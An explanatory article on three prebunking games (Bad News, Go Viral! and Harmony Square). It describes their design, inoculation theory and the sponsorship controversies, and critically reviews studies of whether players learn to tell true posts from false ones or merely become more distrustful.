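# The misinformation games Bad News, Go Viral! and Harmony Square: how they work and what the studies found

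## What are the three games, and how are they supposed to work?

Bad News, Go Viral! and Harmony Square are free browser games in which the player spreads misinformation to learn how it works. Two psychologists at the University of Cambridge, Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, built them with the Dutch media collective DROG and the design agency Gusmanson. Bad News came out in February 2018, Go Viral! in October 2020 and Harmony Square in November 2020, in the week of the American presidential election. Each game takes five to fifteen minutes. The developers hope that players who have faked an outraged post for points will recognise similar posts on Facebook. Researchers have evaluated all three games and disagree about how far the results support this idea.

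### Inoculation theory

When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners of war chose to go to communist China rather than home. Many Americans blamed "brainwashing", and experts wanted schools and the army to teach more American ideals. According to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won’t Believe This* (2024), the psychologist William McGuire thought instead that the prisoners had no practice in defending their beliefs because they had never heard anyone attack them. He compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but falls ill on first contact with a virus.

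In the 1960s he tested the idea on "cultural truisms", beliefs so common that hardly anyone questions them, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal or that antibiotics had greatly benefited humankind. Students who read counterarguments, for example that antibiotics had led to deadly resistant strains, lost much of their confidence in the truism. Students who had first read an essay setting out the counterarguments and refuting them lost far less. This method, called psychological inoculation, builds resistance to persuasion by warning people and showing them a weakened, refuted example of it in advance. In *The Fake News Game*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden divide inoculation into an emotional part and a cognitive part. The emotional part is "threat", recognizing that one's belief is open to attack. The cognitive part is "refutational preemption", being given specific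 arguments for resisting the attack.

McGuire thought that inoculation worked only for beliefs nobody had yet challenged. Van der Linden doubted this and tested inoculation against climate change misinformation with more than 2,000 people online. On average, they guessed that 70% of scientists accept human-caused climate change. When he told them the figure was 97%, their estimates rose, but a misleading claim that 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition against the consensus erased the gain. Participants who were warned about this kind of falsehood beforehand ended at about 84%. Van der Linden and others call the approach prebunking, meaning that they prepare people for misinformation before they meet it instead of correcting it afterwards.

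The climate experiment dealt with only one claim, and each new falsehood would need its own warning. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, argued that this approach is hard to scale and may not carry over from one topic to another. They proposed instead to inoculate people against manipulation techniques that recur across topics, such as impersonation or emotional language. Someone who has learned how a conspiracy theory is put together should then be wary of conspiracy theories about both vaccines and banks.

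They also changed what the learner does. In most inoculation studies, people read a refutation written by someone else. McGuire suspected as early as 1961 that people would gain more from producing the arguments themselves, since that takes more mental work. Roozenbeek and van der Linden went further and had people produce the misinformation. They began with a card game about incidents at Dutch asylum centres, which they tested in a secondary school in the Netherlands. Each group of players took on a character: a denier who plays down the topic, an alarmist, a "clickbait monger" or a conspiracy theorist. The group then assembled a fake news article from cards, and the group whose choices best fitted its character won.

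This differs considerably from McGuire's method, in which students read an explicit rebuttal of each counterargument. A player who builds a misleading article mostly sees how the manipulation works, and the designers hope that this knowledge can replace a rebuttal.

### A round of Bad News

Bad News takes about fifteen minutes. The screen shows text boxes, images and imitation Twitter posts, with meters for followers and credibility on the left. At each step the player sees a short text or a picture, such as a meme or a headline, and picks one of several responses. The player gains followers and credibility by choosing what a real producer of misinformation would choose. A player who lies too blatantly, picks something ridiculous or behaves like a responsible journalist either loses credibility or ends up on a different path through the story. If credibility falls to zero, the player loses.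 Otherwise, the score is the final number of followers.

The player starts as an anonymous account and ends as the owner of a fictional fake news empire, earning a badge for each of six techniques. In the order of play, with the definitions that Roozenbeek and van der Linden give, they are:

- **Impersonation**: posing as a real person or organisation, for example with a slightly altered username. One post in the game comes from a "Joe Bideñ" who has renamed Canada "North North Dakota".
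- **Emotion**: producing material that plays on fear, anger or empathy to get attention.
- **Polarisation**: artificially amplifying existing tensions between groups, such as left and right.
- **Conspiracy**: explaining news events as the work of a small, malicious and secret elite.
- **Discrediting**: answering criticism by attacking the critic, or by denying everything.
- **Trolling**: baiting an audience into a reaction, using any of the other techniques.

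Van der Linden later rearranged the six initials into the acronym DEPICT. The examples are deliberately silly because, in the theory's terms, silliness weakens the dose. A player should learn how a fake account works without believing the example's claims about Canada.

### Go Viral! and Harmony Square

Go Viral! is a five-minute game about COVID-19. It opens with a picture of a cat that turns into a tiger, under the words "Not everything is as it seems". The player tries to collect "likes" by posting about the pandemic, first using emotionally charged language and fake experts. In the last stage, the player pushes a baseless conspiracy theory, which spreads and sets off nationwide protests. The game covers fewer techniques than Bad News and applies them all to one subject. It also adds fake experts, which have no badge in Bad News but are important in health misinformation.

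Harmony Square takes ten minutes and is about elections. It is set in a small neighbourhood whose residents are obsessed with democracy, and the player is hired as "Chief Disinformation Officer" to set them against each other. The game has four levels (Trolling, Emotion, Amplification and Escalation) and covers five techniques. Trolling, emotional language, conspiracy theories and polarisation are carried over from Bad News. The fifth, artificial amplification, means using bots and bought followers to make a message look popular.

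Vice's *Homeland Security Funded This Game About Destabilizing a Small U.S. Town* describes a playthrough. Ashley Ploog is running unopposed for Bear Patroller, and the player uses a website called Arguments & Facts to accuse Ploog of corruption. The player then uses the site to invent a conspiracy about nuclear waste, smear a well-liked newscaster and call a protest in the square before a vice-presidential visit, and by the end the residents hate each other.

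The plot of *Harmony Square* follows a scheme from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps protect elections. In 2019, CISA used a mock quarrel over pineapple on pizza to illustrate five steps of foreign interference. As Roozenbeek and van der Linden explain in *Breaking Harmony Square* (2020), the operator picks a divisive issue, moves accounts into place, amplifies and distorts the conversation, gets it into the mainstream and takes it into the real world. They concede that a game built around free elections has limited use in countries without them.

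### Partners, reach and what became of the sponsors

No government department appears among the original makers of Bad News, though the British Foreign Office later helped with translations. According to the University of Cambridge, a Cambridge fund for COVID-19 research provided the seed money for Go Viral!, the UK Cabinet Office then backed the project, and the World Health Organization and the United Nations promoted it. The Government Communication Service's *GCS International joins the fight against health misinformation worldwide* instead describes the service's international arm as the developer and Cambridge as the partner. CISA and the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department's office against foreign propaganda, supported Harmony Square, and a firm named Park Advisors also took part.

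The three games have together reached millions of people, according to the Pulitzer Center, and some schools have used them. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Bad News Game* page lists the game in 15 languages. Go Viral! had passed 400,000 plays within about a year. According to an internal State Department memo of October 2022, Harmony Square had also passed 400,000 plays, and by then it existed in 18 languages. These play counts do not show how many people finished. It is also unclear how widely schools have used the games. When the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, applied for federal money for its own game, it wrote that Harmony Square was "not used due to lack of integration with the classroom".

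In mid-2026 the lab still offered Bad News free for non-commercial use. The catalogue Journalism Games has only a "last known" address for Harmony Square and no archived copy.

Both American sponsors have since given up or cut back this kind of work. The GEC closed in December 2024, after Congress let its mandate lapse. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that had replaced it, accusing it of censorship and wasting public money (The Japan Times, 2025). In February 2025, CISA put on leave several employees who had worked on misinformation. The next month, CISA (2025) told Congress in a letter that it was taking "appropriate actions" against staff who had done such work, and that it had paused all its election security activities pending a review.

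### Should governments pay for such games?

By 2022 the games faced accusations of censorship. That November Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, published an attack on Cat Park, a sequel to Harmony Square that the GEC had funded. In Cat Park the player joins a campaign against a city's plan to build a park for cats, and creates headlines complaining that the mayor favours elitist pets over road repairs. A billionaire who wants the land turns out to be behind the campaign. Benz argued that young players would learn to associate complaints about wasteful government with disinformation, and he called the game "anti-populist".

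He also objected to how the State Department used the games. Piper (2022) reported that in the October memo, Secretary of State Antony Blinken encouraged American missions to have local people play both Cat Park and Harmony Square ahead of elections as a "disinformation booster-shot". Benz acknowledged in his article that the GEC had already said publicly that it made Cat Park for foreign audiences, but he argued that no law would stop others from bringing the game into American schools. The State Department did not respond when Piper asked whether the game teaches young people to trust official accounts and disbelieve challenges to them.

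The designers' closest answer to this complaint predates it. When the University of Cambridge announced the first Bad News results in 2019, it pointed out that players can choose to make fake news from the left or the right. For the Harmony Square trial, Roozenbeek and van der Linden balanced the political test posts between left and right, and they found that a player's politics made no difference to the effect. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that the games work only on, or against, conservatives, but it doesn't address the plots. In Harmony Square too, the player's first big lie is that a candidate for office is corrupt, and voters are sometimes right to suspect corruption.

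The wider accusation, that the GEC ran a censorship operation, looks weak. In August 2026 a State Department official released documents meant to prove it. DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, went through the 15 reports that the GEC had sent to an academic election-monitoring project in 2020. The GEC did not ask for anything to be taken down in any of them, and in 13 it named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy. DiResta helped to lead that project and so has a stake in the question, but the records are public. The game itself is voluntary and removes no posts, so the objection to it has to rest on what it teaches and on whether a government should choose the lesson.

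### Is misinformation like a virus, and do the techniques give it away?

Other critics accept the designers' good faith but doubt the theory. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case most fully in his 2023 Boston Review article on van der Linden's book *Foolproof*. He argued that nobody wants to catch a virus, but people often seek out misleading stories that flatter their side or justify what they already think. He also argued that most people are not easily misled, because they tend to reject messages that clash with their beliefs. Many hold false beliefs because they distrust reliable sources, he wrote, so teaching them to be suspicious could make things worse.

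Van der Linden still defends the analogy. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that the comparison is "literal" and that researchers can model the spread of misinformation with the same models they use for viruses, sometimes with extra parameters. This answers a narrower question than the one Williams asked. A contagion model can fit how a rumour spreads whether people were duped by it or gladly passed it on, but the case for a vaccine depends on which it was.

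Williams's second argument bears more directly on the games. He argued that whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on how it is phrased, so misinformation has no "DNA" for a player to learn. He gave counterexamples for four of the six badges. Reliable outlets also discredit people, and *Foolproof* tries to discredit the producers of misinformation. Martin Luther King's speeches were emotional. Feminists and anti-racists have polarised opinion, and senior Catholic clergy really did conspire to hide child abuse. He left out impersonation and trolling. Impersonation seems the hardest case for him, because an account that pretends to be someone else is deceptive whatever it posts.

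The psychologist Gordon Pennycook made a similar point in a debate with van der Linden in December 2023. He cited the *New York Times* front page of 24 May 2020, which listed the names of people who had died of COVID-19 under a headline about "an incalculable loss". The page was accurate, but a reader who doubted the pandemic could have called it manipulative. Pennycook argued that because most people see far more true news than false, even a small loss of trust in true news could outweigh the benefit. Van der Linden called the concern valid but replied that people judge more accurately as they learn several markers, and that a reputable paper that runs an alarmist headline deserves to lose a little credibility.

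Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement between Pennycook and van der Linden. Suppose that 5 of every 100 posts a person sees are false, and that 60% of false posts and 20% of true ones use emotional language. That makes 3 false emotional posts and 19 true ones, so a player who distrusts every emotional post is wrong about 19 of those 22. Now suppose that two more techniques appear at the same rates, and that all three occur independently. Of every 100 posts, about 1.1 false ones and 0.8 true ones would use all three, so a post with all three is more likely to be false than true. On these numbers, Pennycook is right about a single marker and van der Linden is right about a combination. Assuming independence favors van der Linden's argument, though, because outrage and conspiracy talk often occur together. In the Harmony Square trial, each test post used just one technique, so the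 trial could not show whether players learn to weigh several at once.

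## Do players trust manipulative posts less after playing?

The designers have tested the games in much the same way each time, using a pre-post design. People rate social media posts, usually for reliability on a scale from 1 to 7, then play, then rate posts again. Reliability ratings for manipulative posts have fallen in almost every such test, usually by a third to half a point. The designers could rule out other explanations better in some studies than in others.

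The designers first tested the card game at the Dutch secondary school, in a pilot published in 2018. They randomly assigned 95 pupils to play or not, and the players found fake news articles somewhat less reliable and less persuasive. The designers called the evidence preliminary. The sample was small and the game dealt with only one topic.

### Surveys inside Bad News

Roozenbeek and van der Linden tested far more people with Bad News. For three months from its launch, they invited players to rate a few posts near the start of the game and again at the end. They collected 43,687 responses, including about 14,200 complete before-and-after pairs. Three of the posts were invented and manipulative. In one, a fake HBO account announced that a salary dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*. Another claimed that rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin, and the third attacked the mainstream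 media as liars. Two other posts, which were true, said that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019.

The average rating of the manipulative posts fell from 2.61 to 2.06, an effect size of d = 0.52. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A fourth manipulative post, on polarisation, had a technical fault at launch. When 885 players rated it later, its average rating fell by only about a quarter of a point (d = 0.16).

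Ratings of the two true posts barely changed, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden took this as a sign that players had not simply become more sceptical. Two posts are weak evidence for that. Both reported famous news, such as Trump wanting a wall, and started near the top of the scale, at 5.85 and 6.34. Players who had grown suspicious of everything could still have rated these posts highly because they already knew the news was true. The researchers acknowledged that familiarity might explain the ratings.

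The survey also had no control group. Roozenbeek and van der Linden thought it wrong to turn away half the visitors to a free educational game, and they argued that such a large sample gave precise estimates. But a precise estimate of the change doesn't show that the game caused it, since people might rate a dubious post lower on second reading without playing. The lack of a control group also affects one of the more hopeful findings, that players who trusted the fake posts most at the start improved most (by 1.06 points, against 0.19 for the rest). People who happen to give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give lower ones the second time anyway.

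*Prebunking interventions based on “inoculation” theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren, 2020) then extended the method to 5,061 players of the Swedish, German, Greek and Polish versions. The small Swedish pilot closely copied the English survey, with three manipulative posts and three true ones. Ratings of the manipulative posts fell (d = 0.24), and those of the true posts did not change significantly. The other three surveys used six manipulative posts, one for each badge, to cover the techniques missing from the English and Swedish surveys. Ratings of these posts also fell, with effects of 0.41 in German, 0.36 in Greek and 0.33 in Polish. However, those three surveys included no true posts, and none of the four had a control group.

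### A control group playing Tetris

Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added the missing control group in *Good News about Bad News*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to play either Bad News or Tetris for fifteen minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated 18 invented posts, three for each technique, and their confidence in each judgement.

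The paper's sample size is 196 in the abstract and 197 in the methods section, but the two groups, of 96 and 102, add up to 198. The correct figure is probably 198, because the main test has 196 degrees of freedom, which for two groups means 198 people. The abstract may give the degrees of freedom by mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results.

Ratings fell by 0.36 points more among Bad News players than among Tetris players, which Basol and colleagues report as d = 0.60. The effect varied a lot by technique, from 0.14 for polarisation to 0.58 for discrediting. The overall figure is the 0.36-point gap divided by the spread of people's changes, about 0.6 points. Another common method divides the gap by the spread of the ratings themselves, 0.85 points, which would give about 0.42. Most of the effect sizes in these studies use the spread of changes, so points on the scale are easier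 to interpret.

Confidence also rose, by 0.27 points more than in the Tetris group (d = 0.52). Basol and colleagues stress that the gain appeared only among people who had moved their reliability ratings "in the right direction", but the evidence for this is weak. Bad News players gained 0.31 points more than Tetris players among those people, and 0.14 points more among everyone else, a smaller group. The published figures leave a good chance that the two gains do not really differ. All 18 posts were also manipulative, so the right direction was always down, and someone who had come to distrust everything would have counted as correct and confident.

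### Did the test itself produce the effect?

In all these studies, people rated the same posts before and after playing. The drop might therefore have been specific to those posts (an item effect). Or the first round of ratings might have changed the later answers, for instance by alerting players to what the researchers were looking for (a testing effect). The designers tested for both effects in two online studies of Bad News (2,159 participants), published in a 2021 journal issue.

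To test for the item effect, the researchers made two sets of posts. Some players rated set A before the game and set B after it, and the others did the reverse. They could then compare ratings of set A by people who had played with ratings by people who had not yet played, without showing anyone the same post twice.

To check for a testing effect, the researchers used psychologist Richard Solomon's three-group design. In its classic form, one group takes a test before and after the treatment, a second takes both tests without the treatment, and a third gets the treatment and only the later test. If treated people give the same final ratings whether or not they took the early test, the early test made no difference.

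The designers found no testing effect, but the choice of posts did influence the results somewhat. Players still improved at spotting the techniques. The designers also concluded that Bad News does not make people more sceptical of real news. But in an experiment from the same group (Maertens, 2020), 58 Bad News players rated true posts lower on a later test (5.30) than before the game (5.71). Maertens suspected that this was due to the small number of true posts and how they interacted with the design, and noted that ratings of real news had risen in the related study. If a few posts can determine whether trust in real news rises or falls, neither result is strong evidence.

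### Misinformation that had really circulated

The researchers made up most of the earlier test posts themselves. This kept people from recognising stories they had already seen, but it didn't show whether the game helps with misinformation that other people write. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested this in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) with two new surveys inside Bad News, again without a control group.

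In the first, 1,216 players rated nine posts before and after the game. Six were real examples of the six techniques, such as "Exposing the shadow 'elite' controlling the world". One was a falsehood about the coronavirus, and two were true reports from Reuters and the Associated Press. Ratings of the misinformation fell from 2.58 to 2.22 (d = 0.37). Ratings of the true posts also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18 (d = 0.10), mostly because of one post about Brexit. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the loss of trust in real news as much the smaller effect. That is true of the effect sizes, but in points, ratings of the true posts fell about half as much as ratings of the misinformation.

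The other survey was a harder test because its headlines used none of the game's techniques. The 968 players judged the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before playing and a different eight afterwards. Ratings of false headlines fell only slightly overall, from 2.52 to 2.41 (d = 0.10), and the whole drop came from one of the two sets, set A. People who had played rated the false headlines in that set at 2.41, against 2.66 among people who had not. For set B, the ratings were 2.40 among people who had played and 2.36 among people who had not.

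The average rating of true headlines stayed at 4.58, but players who started with set A rated them lower after the game and players who started with set B rated them higher. Roozenbeek and colleagues attribute this to the headlines, since the true ones in set A had seemed more accurate from the start. They still call the overall result partial "cross-protection", meaning that the game helps a little even against misinformation it does not cover. The support for that is weak, because the effect appeared with one set of headlines but not the other.

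### Harmony Square and its replication

The Harmony Square trial used both a control group and real misinformation. *Breaking Harmony Square* reports that 296 people played the game and 385 played Tetris. All rated the reliability of 16 manipulative posts before and after playing, eight of them real and eight invented. Ratings fell more among Harmony Square players, with almost the same effect for real posts (d = 0.51) as for invented ones (d = 0.54). This supports the earlier studies, because it suggests that using invented posts had not exaggerated the effect.

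Roozenbeek and van der Linden also asked how likely people were to forward each post. Willingness fell by about 0.15 points more among players than in the Tetris group (d = 0.27 to 0.28). It was low to begin with, averaging a little above 2 out of 7, and people may still forward posts they say they would not. Confidence rose by a similarly modest amount (d = 0.30).

The trial had no true posts because, according to *Breaking Harmony Square*, the game aims to teach people to spot manipulation, not to tell good content from bad. The paper discloses that DROG paid Roozenbeek for his work on the game's content, and states that neither DROG nor the American sponsors had any part in the study.

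Three years later, Neylan, Biddlestone and colleagues (2023) published what they called a conceptual replication, *How to “inoculate” against multimodal misinformation*. They kept the design and the 16 posts but replaced Harmony Square with Cat Park, a game that covers the same five techniques and adds doctored images and memes. Among 380 people from English-speaking countries outside the United States, Cat Park had a large effect on reliability ratings (d = 0.95) and a medium one on willingness to share (d = 0.54). Because the study did not retest Harmony Square, these results support the general method more than that particular game.

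Confidence did not rise significantly this time. Neylan and colleagues suggest that seeing how easily people can fake a photograph may have left players less sure of themselves. They acknowledge that, because they didn't test true posts, they cannot rule out that players came to find all information unreliable. They also excluded 18 of the 199 people assigned to Cat Park, mainly for leaving the survey blank, but none of the 199 assigned to Tetris. If the people who gave up on the game were the least receptive to it, the result would look somewhat better than it should.

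### Go Viral! against infographics

The Go Viral! studies come closest to a full test, because one of them had both a control group and equal numbers of true and false posts. *Towards psychological herd immunity* (Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) first reports an in-game survey of 1,771 adults. Players rated how manipulative each post was, so a higher rating here meant less trust. After they played, the average rating rose from 5.61 to 6.07 (d = 0.52) for three pieces of COVID-19 misinformation but hardly changed for three true posts (2.63 to 2.66). Fewer than one in five of those who finished the game had answered the survey, and this survey again had no control group.

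The researchers then ran a preregistered trial, fixing their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The 1,777 participants took part in English, French or German. One group played Go Viral!, another played Tetris for at least five minutes, and the third read UNESCO infographics. According to the University of Cambridge, the infographics pointed out common features of COVID-19 conspiracy theories, such as talk of a "secret plot". Everyone rated nine true posts and nine pieces of misinformation, with the sources blacked out.

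The table sets the results beside those of the earlier trials. It shows the average change in points on the seven-point scale.

| Game and posts | Game players | Tetris players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, invented posts (reliability) | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Harmony Square, real misinformation (reliability) | −0.52 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Harmony Square, invented posts (reliability) | −0.44 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
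| Cat Park, real and invented posts (reliability) | −0.65 | −0.11 | −0.54 |
| Go Viral!, misinformation (manipulativeness) | +0.45 | +0.08 | +0.37 |
| Go Viral!, true posts (manipulativeness) | +0.51 | +0.15 | +0.36 |

Go Viral! made people more suspicious of misinformation by about as much as the other games had. It also raised their suspicion of true posts nearly as much. Basol and colleagues mention only the misinformation result in their abstract. In the text, they call the findings on real news "somewhat ambiguous" and suggest an item effect, meaning that the result may depend on the particular posts used. But they also note that the true posts whose ratings had stayed flat in the in-game survey drew more suspicion in the trial. In the game's favour, misinformation started higher on the scale, at around 5.3 against 3.1 for true posts, so its ratings had less room to rise. Players also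 became no less willing to share true posts, and their extra suspicion of these posts was gone a week later.

The infographics had a weaker but more selective effect. Readers' ratings of misinformation rose by 0.10 points more than the Tetris group's (d = 0.17), while their ratings of true posts rose no more than that group's. Basol and colleagues emphasise that the game had the larger effect on misinformation. The comparison was not quite even, because players had to finish the game and enter a completion code, while readers could scroll past the infographics as fast as they liked.

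The infographics also help address a possible problem with all the Tetris trials. Tetris does not mention misinformation, so people who have just played a game about fake news might give posts lower ratings merely because fake news is on their minds. If a reminder were enough, the infographics should have worked about as well as the game, unless people barely read them.

### What a lower average leaves open

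People who have just played one of these games trust manipulative posts less than people who have just played Tetris. The designers have found this with all three games and with Cat Park, for both real and invented misinformation. Van der Linden co-authored all of these evaluations. The control groups and the swapped sets of posts make it unlikely that repeated testing produced the whole effect.

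The meaning of the lower ratings is less clear. A player who has learned to recognise conspiracy theories and emotional bait may rate manipulative posts lower, but so may a player who has only learned to distrust everything online. A test containing only manipulative posts can't distinguish between the two, and the Harmony Square and Cat Park trials and the controlled trial of Bad News all used such tests. When researchers did include true posts, ratings of them stayed level, rose or fell depending on the study. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham found that playing increased response bias, the general tendency to call posts true or false whatever they are, without improving players' ability to tell true posts from false ones.

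## Do players get better at telling true from false, or only more distrustful?

Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate better recognition of false posts from general distrust. The theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. Operators differed in how well they told the two apart, which is called discrimination, and in how quickly they raised the alarm whatever was on the screen, which is called response bias. For news, discrimination is the ability to tell true posts from false ones.

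### A worked example

Suppose that before the game, a player sees ten true and ten false posts and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After the game, the player believes only two of the false ones. Whether the game helped the player tell true from false depends on how many of the true posts the player still believes.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
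|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After, if the player tells them apart better | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After, if the player is only more distrustful | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

A study that showed only false posts would record the same success in both cases. The last two columns come from these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

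H is the hit rate, the share of true posts the player believes, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of false posts the player believes. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25.

The theory assumes that every post seems true to some degree, with one bell curve for true posts and another for false ones. True posts seem truer on average, but the curves overlap, and the player believes any post above a personal cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the curves is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A higher c means more distrust. It also rises in the middle row of the table, because that player believes fewer posts in total. A rise in c is therefore not a problem in itself, but it is worrying if d′ does not rise too.

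Comparing how far belief fell for true and for false posts doesn't solve the problem, because distrust alone can lower belief in false posts more. A more trusting player might start out believing 90% of true posts and 57% of false ones. Growing distrust, with d′ fixed at 1.09, could bring these figures down to 80% and 40%, a drop of 10 points for true posts and 17 for false ones.

Most of the game studies used seven-point ratings, which allow a fuller method called ROC (receiver operating characteristic) analysis. The analyst first counts only posts rated 7 as believed, then those rated 6 or higher, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, while good discrimination bends the curve towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from .5 for guessing to 1 for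 perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true post gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. If a player only becomes more distrustful, both rates fall along the same curve and the area stays the same.

### The re-analysis of the designers' data

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to the designers' own results. The two psychologists, from the University of Southampton, found five papers with usable ratings of both true and false posts, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve. For response bias they used an index called B″D, which runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false:

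B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

In the worked example, the distrustful player's index would go from −0.45 to +0.45.

One of the five papers was a trial comparing Bad News with Tetris. Basol and colleagues reported results for 18 manipulative posts but did not mention that participants had also rated three true ones. When the true posts were included, the area under the ROC curve rose from .73 to .75 among Bad News players and from .70 to .71 among Tetris players, and neither change was statistically significant. Distrust rose clearly among Bad News players (d = 0.47) and hardly at all among Tetris players.

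In the survey from the launch of Bad News, players did get better at telling true posts from false ones, and the area under the ROC curve rose from .88 to .91 (d = 0.17). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the two true posts being well known. Players gave those posts the top score 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for the more obscure true posts in the Tetris trial.

In the experiment with two swapped sets of posts, players became more distrustful of set A but did not get significantly better at telling true posts from false ones. With set B, neither measure changed. People had rated the true and false posts in set B further apart from the start, so distrust may grow mainly where posts are ambiguous.

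In the Go Viral! in-game survey, players got very slightly better at telling true from false (their score rose from .89 to .90). The controlled trial found no improvement straight after play. A week later the players did better, but so did the control group, who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used different posts, which were probably easier.

Pooling all the experiments, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, improved by d = 0.17 in the groups that played one of the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, which was not a significant difference. Distrust rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a significant difference. They argue that increasing distrust without a significant improvement in discrimination can do harm, since a person who rejects sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may be worse off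 than one who believes that 5G masts spread the disease.

Their title says that the games "do not improve discrimination", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4 for the games' advantage over the comparison groups, a range that includes both no benefit and a useful one. Most of the tests had only two or three true posts, which makes each person's score very rough. The evidence that players became more distrustful is firmer than the evidence that their discrimination did not improve.

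### The exceptions

Two years later, the same researchers and a third Southampton psychologist published an overview of the Bad News results, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). The table shows most of the effect sizes it lists for the game. A positive figure in the last column means more distrust, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| Bad News study | Participants | Discrimination (d) | Response bias (d) |
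|---|---|---|---|
| Launch survey | about 14,000 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Tetris trial, Bad News players | 96 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Swapped posts, set A | 480 | 0.16 | 0.39* |
| Swapped posts, set B | 480 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Real misinformation | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Headlines without the techniques, set A | 968 | 0.13* | 0.19* |
| Headlines without the techniques, set B | 968 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Game alone, in a trial of feedback exercises | part of 2,558 | −0.05 | 0.35* |
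| Swedish pupils | 516 | 0.06* | not available |
| Adults at Indian universities | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |

Players' ability to tell true from false improved significantly in four of the table's ten rows. The fame of the true posts probably explains the gain in the launch survey, and another gain appeared with one set of headlines but not with the other. The remaining evidence of improvement comes from Sweden and India.

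In the Swedish classroom study by Axelsson, Nygren, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, the average area under the ROC curve for pupils aged 16 to 19 rose from .87 to .91 after they played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call the effect negligible because its size was 0.06, but that figure cannot be an ordinary Cohen's d. On a scale that ends at 1, scores averaging .87 can have a standard deviation of at most about .34, so a rise of .04 gives a d above 0.1. With the spread seen in other Bad News studies, it would be about 0.2. Perhaps 0.06 is eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains, which would correspond to a d of about 0.25 when the same people are tested twice. The pupils' gain was therefore probably small rather than negligible. However, the study had no control group, and the pupils rated the same posts both times.

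The Indian result is the largest in the table. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023) had 1,002 people rate two true and six false Indian headlines, play Bad News, and then rate eight different ones. Everyone saw the same set first, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants recruited online and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. The average area was .73 before the game and .72 after it. In a Bayesian test, the data were about ten times as likely if there was no change as if there was one. Overall distrust did not rise significantly.

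This follow-up weakens the Indian finding but does not show what caused the original gain. If easier headlines had caused it, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved too, and they did not. The headlines were older by then, and the participants may also have differed, because Iyengar and colleagues had recruited through colleges, with staff collecting the data. The follow-up was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but not one of 0.10. It also kept the original headlines and had no control group. Each test included only two true posts, so a changed rating for one of them can move a person's area by as much as .5.

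### Tests by other researchers

Graham reports the broadest independent test, which took place in Canada. Four teams of psychology undergraduates, working separately, each repeated the Tetris trial with an updated version of Bad News and many more true tweets. The teams departed from the original method in different ways, but all four found that players believed both false and true tweets less, by about the same amount. Across 353 students, the ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change significantly (p = .70).

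False tweets still outnumbered true ones in these tests, which may have affected the results. According to Graham, an earlier experiment by Maertens and colleagues found that Bad News raised trust in true posts when the test contained equal numbers of true and false posts, but not when most were false. People who see many false posts may become suspicious of the whole test. Graham also pointed out that the starting ratings can make a game appear to work when it has only made players more distrustful. If the false posts seem believable at first and the true ones doubtful, general distrust can lower the ratings of the false posts further than those of the true ones.

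Two other studies found no benefit. Seabrooke and colleagues cite an experiment from their own group in which 282 Americans played Bad News, did one of two other training tasks or did nothing, and then judged new headlines. The groups' judgements did not differ. Loughnan's master's thesis, *Mood, Threat, and Gamified Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, compared Go Viral! with an unrelated video among 368 people. Players gave unreliable headlines lower ratings, but the results for telling reliable from unreliable headlines favoured the people who had watched the video.

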